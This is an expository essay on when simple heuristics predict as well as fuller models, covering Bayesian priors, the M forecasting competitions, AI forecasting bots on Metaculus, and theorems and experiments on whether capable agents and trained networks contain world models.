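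Defenders of heuristics can reasonably reply that Parpart and colleagues could see which prior was best because they had the test results for the whole range of priors. A person with 20 examples has to choose a prior before knowing the answers, and a poor choice could do worse than tallying. The theorem that more information never hurts a Bayesian also assumes a correctly specified model, and Grünwald and van Ommen's regression is an example of the damage a wrong model can do.

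A reasoner can learn a good prior from other problems. In 2025 the computer scientist Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial data sets. It predicted better than earlier machine-learning methods on real data sets with up to 10,000 cases. They didn't compare it with take-the-best or tallying, but its success makes the defenders' reply less convincing. A reasoner doesn't have to estimate everything from 20 examples if it has seen many similar problems. People have also seen many similar problems, and may have learned some of their heuristics from them.

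### Forecasting sales

Businesses often have far more data than this. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has spent decades testing which methods they should use. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon compared 22 methods on 111 series of business and economic figures, and a very simple method predicted best. He later organised the M competitions, a series of open forecasting contests.

A typical simple method in these contests is exponential smoothing, which moves each forecast part of the way toward the latest figure. If a baker expected to sell 10 loaves but sold 20, moving 30% of the way makes the next forecast 13. More elaborate versions also follow trends and seasons.

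In the first three competitions, simple methods did about as well as sophisticated ones. The fourth, M4, used 100,000 time series, and pure machine learning still did worse than standard statistical methods, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The winning method (Smyl, 2020) combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. But *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the top two entries were only about as accurate as the median of four ordinary statistical forecasts.

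Machine learning won the fifth contest outright. Teams forecast four weeks of daily sales at Walmart for 3,049 products in ten stores, and for totals at various levels, 42,840 series in all. Five teams, all using machine learning, beat the best version of exponential smoothing by more than 20%. But only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat it at all, and more than half did worse than a forecast that just repeated the last figure.

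The teams could train their models on up to 59 million daily sales figures. Nearly all of the top 50 trained on many series at once, so they could use patterns from similar products to forecast a product with few sales. Teams could also use prices, holidays and promotions. Adding promotions and special events made even exponential smoothing about 6% more accurate. On the bias–variance account, fuller models should win under these conditions because there is enough data to estimate their parameters. But several things had changed since M4, and the contest doesn't show how much each contributed.

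The complicated entries also used simple rules. The top three teams all averaged several models with equal weights, and the winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, averaged six for each series. This is much like tallying, which gives equal weight to cues rather than models. Choosing among forecasts was harder. At some point 672 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten exponential smoothing, but 257 of them picked a worse one for the final scoring, probably because the results of their own tests were misleading.

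Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, thinks the organisers paid too little attention to how well the simple method did. The winner beat the simple method on only 58.5% of series, and the simple method beat all five top teams on 19.3%. The winner could still have a large overall lead because sales of one product in one store make up about 71% of the series but only a twelfth of the score. Those sales are so erratic that no method can forecast them well. The winners gained more on sales totals, where trends and seasons are easier to see.

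Some of the improvement may have no practical value. In Kolassa's example, a store can order a product only in packs of eight, so it orders one pack whether the forecast is four units or six. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 could be ordered singly. On the other hand, Walmart runs few special promotions, which makes its sales unusually easy to forecast with exponential smoothing. Kolassa expects fuller models to have a clearer advantage at stores that promote heavily.

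### Forecasting the news

A sales forecaster can usually assume that next month will resemble the months before it. Forecasting tournaments also include questions about events with no past record to go on. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots compete with each other and with ten professional human forecasters. In spring 2026 the questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Nobody has a detailed model of the world that covers all of these questions.

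Forecasting bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters on Metaculus, which compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professionals. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer 2026 gap about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in late August. The Cup is open to everyone.

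Both people and bots use heuristics for these questions. Metaculus instructs its own bots to work out what will happen if nothing changes and to give that outcome extra weight, because the world usually changes slowly. These bots are simple by the tournament's standards, with one set of instructions and a summary of the news. One came first in early 2025 and another came second the next quarter, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. According to its maker, the spring 2026 winner ran several kinds of research at once and combined repeated forecasts. More elaborate bots have therefore overtaken the simple ones, although Metaculus doesn't claim to know which parts of the winner's design helped.

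Weighting forecasts equally also has limits. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Equal weighting seems to work best when the forecasters are about equally good, just as tallying works best when the cues are about equally useful.

For some of its questions, another contest, ForecastBench, gives forecasters the current price from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Copying that price is about as simple as a rule can be. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found 442 forecasters that did worse than the price and none that reliably did better. An AI system and the median of the superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, were among those that came closest.

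This complicates the claim in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). On the market questions, the models and superforecasters may have scored equally only because both stayed close to the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes the claim, partly using a small sample of the company's own client work, but the company has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. Copying the price works, like the Norway rats' rule for choosing food, because it relies on what others have already learned, so the price would stop being informative if everyone copied it.

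### When the trend steepens

Putting extra weight on the status quo is a good rule for most questions about the next few months, but it is much riskier when something is growing quickly. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little.

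Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was that AI wouldn't solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

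Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This resembles the intermediate priors that did well on the 20 data sets. Forecasting between two trends can be the best policy on average and still fail badly when one of them turns out to be right, so Todd's misses don't show that his approach was unreasonable.

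His other mistake was easier to avoid. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. The assumption that nothing will change is ambiguous for a growing quantity. Suppose a score has gone from 2% to 4% in a year. In three more years it will be 4% if the score stays the same, 10% if the yearly gain stays the same, and 32% if the score keeps doubling. The status quo heuristic doesn't determine which of these to predict, so the forecaster has to decide.

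Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Over the same period, then, expecting little change gave accurate forecasts for the economy as a whole but not for AI's abilities.

This record is less damning than it looks, because most of the misses had the same cause. AI progress sped up, so they are closer to one error than to many independent ones. Metaculus's questions are more varied and give better evidence of how people forecast in general. Todd also suggests that anyone who took company leaders' predictions for the next six months, and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true, would have done pretty well. But he found that rule by looking back at the same 18 months, so there won't be much reason to trust it unless it also works on the next 18.

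### A test that could separate the explanations

Heuristics might predict well because they suit the structure of their environment, because they have low variance when data are scarce, or because they approximate a good prior. Researchers might also have given them good cues to begin with. The contests so far don't distinguish well between these explanations, but a new contest could.

The organisers would draw data sets at random from a large collection and fix every method in advance. They would compare take-the-best, tallying, ordinary regression, and a regression with an intermediate prior, whose strength they would set using only other data sets. They would train each method on samples ranging from five to several hundred comparisons and test it on new objects. If Parpart and colleagues are right, the regression with the intermediate prior should predict at least as well as the heuristics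 at every sample size. If the heuristics predicted better with small samples, their defenders would be right that a suitable prior is too hard to choose in advance.

The organisers could then separate out the data sets where each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. If take-the-best succeeds because it fits that structure, it should predict about as well as regression on those data sets, however large the sample. If it succeeds only because it has low variance, it should lose its lead on every data set as the sample grows. The house-price result suggests that low variance is the reason, but it comes from only one data set.

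To find out how much the researchers' choice of cues matters, the organisers could rerun the contest with 200 cues per data set, most of them irrelevant, and no information about whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. Şimşek and Buckmann's single cue did almost as well as logistic regression, so it is plausible that much of the accuracy came from someone having already chosen a short list of cues. A heuristic that failed on the long list could still be useful, but its user would need another way to get the short list.

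None of this would show how people make their predictions. Parpart's team point out that people may seem to use take-the-best when they are using all the cues but giving some of them little weight. An experimenter could test this by asking fans to predict a series of matches in which Rovers always lead on the first cue that separates the teams, but more and more of the later cues favour United. A fan who uses take-the-best would keep picking Rovers just as quickly and confidently, while a fan who weighs all the cues would start to hesitate and might eventually switch to United.

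## Does success across many tasks require a model of the world?

A football fan can use take-the-best to pick winners without understanding how a match unfolds, because the fan uses the rule for only one kind of question. A manager who has to choose a team, plan its training and time its substitutions needs many rules, and together they might amount to a model of football. A model here means information from which someone could predict what is likely to follow each action. Some theorists argue that nothing can succeed at a wide enough range of goals without a model of its world.

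### The good regulator theorem

An early version of the argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system both successfully and simply must model that system. They concluded that a brain, to the extent that it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

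In their setup, the system produces an event, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log p(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. The regulator could lower the entropy by shifting probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall, so it isn't one of the best. If the two responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator would be simpler with only one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to a given event in the same way.

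Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule from events to responses a model of the system. By that standard, an outfielder who sets a running speed from the angle of gaze has a model of the ball, even though the player can't say where it will land. A rule can meet this standard even if it ignores the system. Water in an open pan boils at about 100°C however high the flame is, so a regulator that never touches the pan keeps the temperature steady, and its single response to every flame counts as a model of the stove. Entropy also measures only how steady the outcomes are, so a regulator that produced the same bad outcome every time would count as successful.

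Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that whenever an agent performs a regulation task, an observer can still *interpret* it in model-like terms. This result covers more cases, but because the interpretation is always available, it is weak evidence about what is inside the agent.

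### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about a more demanding kind of model. They define a model as an estimate of the probability *p* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They were responding to a tradition that goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of the world.

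The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the door, push it, and have it open", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The only other assumption about how the agent works is that it doesn't randomise.

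Suppose a robot lives in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. A tester who doesn't know this figure can recover it from the robot's choices:

1. Offer the robot a choice between two goals. For one, it must start by turning left, then push the door on 100 occasions and have it open *at most k* times. For the other, it must start by turning right, then do the same and have the door open *more than k* times.
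2. Start with a low *k* and raise it until the robot's first move changes from right to left.
3. Divide that value of *k* by 100.

A perfect robot changes its choice at *k* = 30, because the door has a 46% chance of opening at most 29 times and a 55% chance of opening at most 30 times. The tester gets the right answer without looking inside the robot or asking it to predict anything. The tester can build a model of the whole building by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

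An imperfect robot may change too early or too late, but only by a limited amount, since it can choose the less likely goal only when the two chances are fairly close. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the sticky door, this gives the following limits:

| Maximum depth of goals | Perfect robot | At least half the best chance | At least a tenth of the best chance |
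|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

A robot that keeps up even a modest success rate on very long goals must therefore carry accurate information about the door.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the door has a one in 1,000 chance of coming off its hinges, a perfect robot with goals up to depth 201 could be wrong about that probability by 0.003, three times its true value. Its choices would be the same if the door could never come off. A very capable agent can therefore contain no information about the kind of rare possibility that sceptics worry about.

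The theorem also does not show that agents need models for immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that when every goal must be met at the next step, a tester can learn nothing about the size of any probability from even a perfect agent's choices. A robot that must open one of two doors now only has to know which is likelier to open, so it will choose the same door whether the chances are 30% and 20% or 90% and 80%. The tester can learn more from longer goals by adjusting them until the robot is nearly indifferent, much as someone can weigh an object on a balance by adding small weights to the other side.

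### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For example, a perfect robot would rather bet on the sticky door staying shut three times in a row (0.7³, or 34%) than on its opening once (30%), but would rather bet on its opening once than on its staying shut four times in a row (24%). Someone who knew only these two choices could work out that the door opens between 27.6% and 31.8% of the time.

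The test environment had 20 states and five actions, with randomly generated probabilities. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with the least training and goals up to depth 10 to 0.031 with the most training and goals up to depth 600. Training mattered more than goal depth. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, raising the maximum depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because these agents had poor information about the environment.

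Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on success at every goal. But these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment was a fair test of whether choices alone can reveal one. It doesn't show that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

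### How much the test goals demand

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below one half. If δ were one half or more, an agent could choose its first move by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also extended it to agents that can't fully see their state, including an agent to which every state looks the same. Even that agent must know its world, which seems odd. It can still achieve the test goals because they refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first move, the robot can wander at random, because it will eventually have pushed the door 100 times. It doesn't need to know where the door is and may achieve the goal without noticing. It needs only the probability that the door opens and enough arithmetic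 to tell which of two totals is more likely.

Cifuentes points out that the agent would not need to know the underlying world if its goals referred only to what it can observe, and that adding a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. So the result depends heavily on an unusual set of goals. These goals are close to direct questions about probabilities, so it isn't surprising that an agent that does well on all of them must know those probabilities.

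Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. To choose well, the robot must know which is more likely to work, and a rule of thumb could be enough for that. It needs the probabilities themselves only when it faces many finely graded versions of the choice. A truly general agent would face them, but a person or animal with a wide range of everyday skills might not, which makes it harder to apply the theorem to ordinary success.

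The assumptions also describe one of Savage's small worlds. Richens and colleagues expect agents to have more difficulty in larger and less visible worlds. If an agent cannot have an accurate model of its world, their theorem implies that it cannot keep its failure rate low on every long goal. A bounded reasoner in such a world can still be reliable, but over a narrower range of goals.

### Good choices from wrong values

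Research on misspecified learning seems to suggest that success doesn't require an accurate model. Suppose three options have true average rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and a learner estimates them at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Every estimate is wrong, and the last is double the true value. But the ranking is right, so the learner picks the best option and its errors don't lower its average reward.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, worked out when a learner with a wrong model can still count on choosing well. In one example, two options pay 20 and 18, but the learner's formula assumes that the first always pays three times as much as the second. If the learner has tried only the first option, it estimates the payoffs at 20 and 6.7. If it has tried only the second, it estimates them at 54 and 18. Any mixture of trials gives estimates between these, so the learner always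 correctly chooses the first option, even though the formula is off by far more than the two-point difference between the options.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove that two standard learning methods have a total regret of order √*T* over *T* rounds whenever the best option still ranks highest in this way, however the learner has divided its trials. They prove a similar result for decisions with several steps, where a learner can find a nearly optimal policy despite arbitrarily large errors in its values. Earlier research had focused on the worst case, in which a learner with a false model keeps losing a fixed amount of reward every round.

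Changing the payoffs to 18 and 20 would produce the worst case. The formula would still favour the first option, and the learner would lose two points nearly every time. Like a heuristic, the formula is reliable only in environments that suit it.

Banerjee and Gopalan's result is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues because their learner pursues one fixed reward. New goals would expose the errors in its estimates. Suppose the learner with estimates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 can have either two turns with the third option or one turn with the second. It chooses the two turns because it expects 0.8 from them and only 0.5 from the single turn. But the two turns actually yield 0.4 in total, and the single turn would have yielded 0.6. The learner can pick the best single option if it ranks the options correctly, but to compare combinations it needs roughly correct estimates of their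 rewards.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can also look for models of the world in trained neural networks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. It predicted almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

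Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces, then had a program search for the formula that best fit its predictions. They got a different formula for each sample of solar systems. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which depends on one mass and not on distance. As a check, they gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

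Vafa's team found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. When the team trained one further to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had the pieces wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. The network seems to have kept as much of the board as it needed to continue the game. The team concludes that such networks behave as if they had learned separate heuristics for each task rather than one model of the world.

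Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and labeled each one separately, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out distances. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

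What the networks then learned depended on how many past positions they could see. Liu's team tested this by using linear probes to check whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity matched a given quantity.

| Past positions visible | Match with gravitational force (*R*²) | Match with the shape of the orbit (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

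When given two positions, the network represented the force, as Newton's theory does. When given 100, it represented the planet's elliptical orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

A network that lacks Newton's law may therefore still have a model of the orbit's shape, rather than its cause. Such a model is enough to predict planets on familiar paths, but it would help much less if a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse. These results come from small networks trained for a single purpose, so they are weak evidence about large general-purpose systems. A linear probe also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues did not repeat Vafa's test of further training, so it is unclear whether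 their Newtonian network would apply the right law to a new task.

### Containing a model while using heuristics

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that an agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. The agent could therefore still rely on heuristics. A taxi driver, for example, might memorise which way to turn at every corner for every destination in a city, and never consult a map, even a mental one. A stranger who asked about every corner and every destination could still use the driver's answers to draw much of the street plan. In this sense, a large enough collection of rules contains a model even if each rule is a simple heuristic.

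A small collection of rules doesn't have to contain a model of the world. Questioning a driver who knows only the way to the airport would reveal very little about the city, and a pilot using the windshield rule learns almost nothing about the plane except where it is heading. So the theorem doesn't conflict with the ecological tradition's best examples, which are rules for one job. The two would conflict only if someone claimed that a handful of such rules could handle every long goal in an environment.

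Researchers still disagree about how capable agents work, and an experiment could test this by changing one fact about a simulated city. Researchers would train agents to reach many destinations in the city, without building in a model, and use the procedure of Richens and colleagues to check that the agents' choices encode the street plan. They would then close one bridge and let each agent discover the closure on trips to a single destination. Finally, they would test each agent on trips to other destinations for which the best route used to cross the bridge.

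An agent that plans with a shared model should immediately avoid the closed bridge on all these trips, whereas an agent with a separate rule for each destination should keep driving to it until it relearns each route. An intermediate result would be an agent that adjusts its routes to nearby destinations but not to distant ones, which would suggest several partial models, each covering a district. The researchers would also need to ask the agents to predict what happens at the bridge, because an agent could have an up-to-date model and still plan badly with it.
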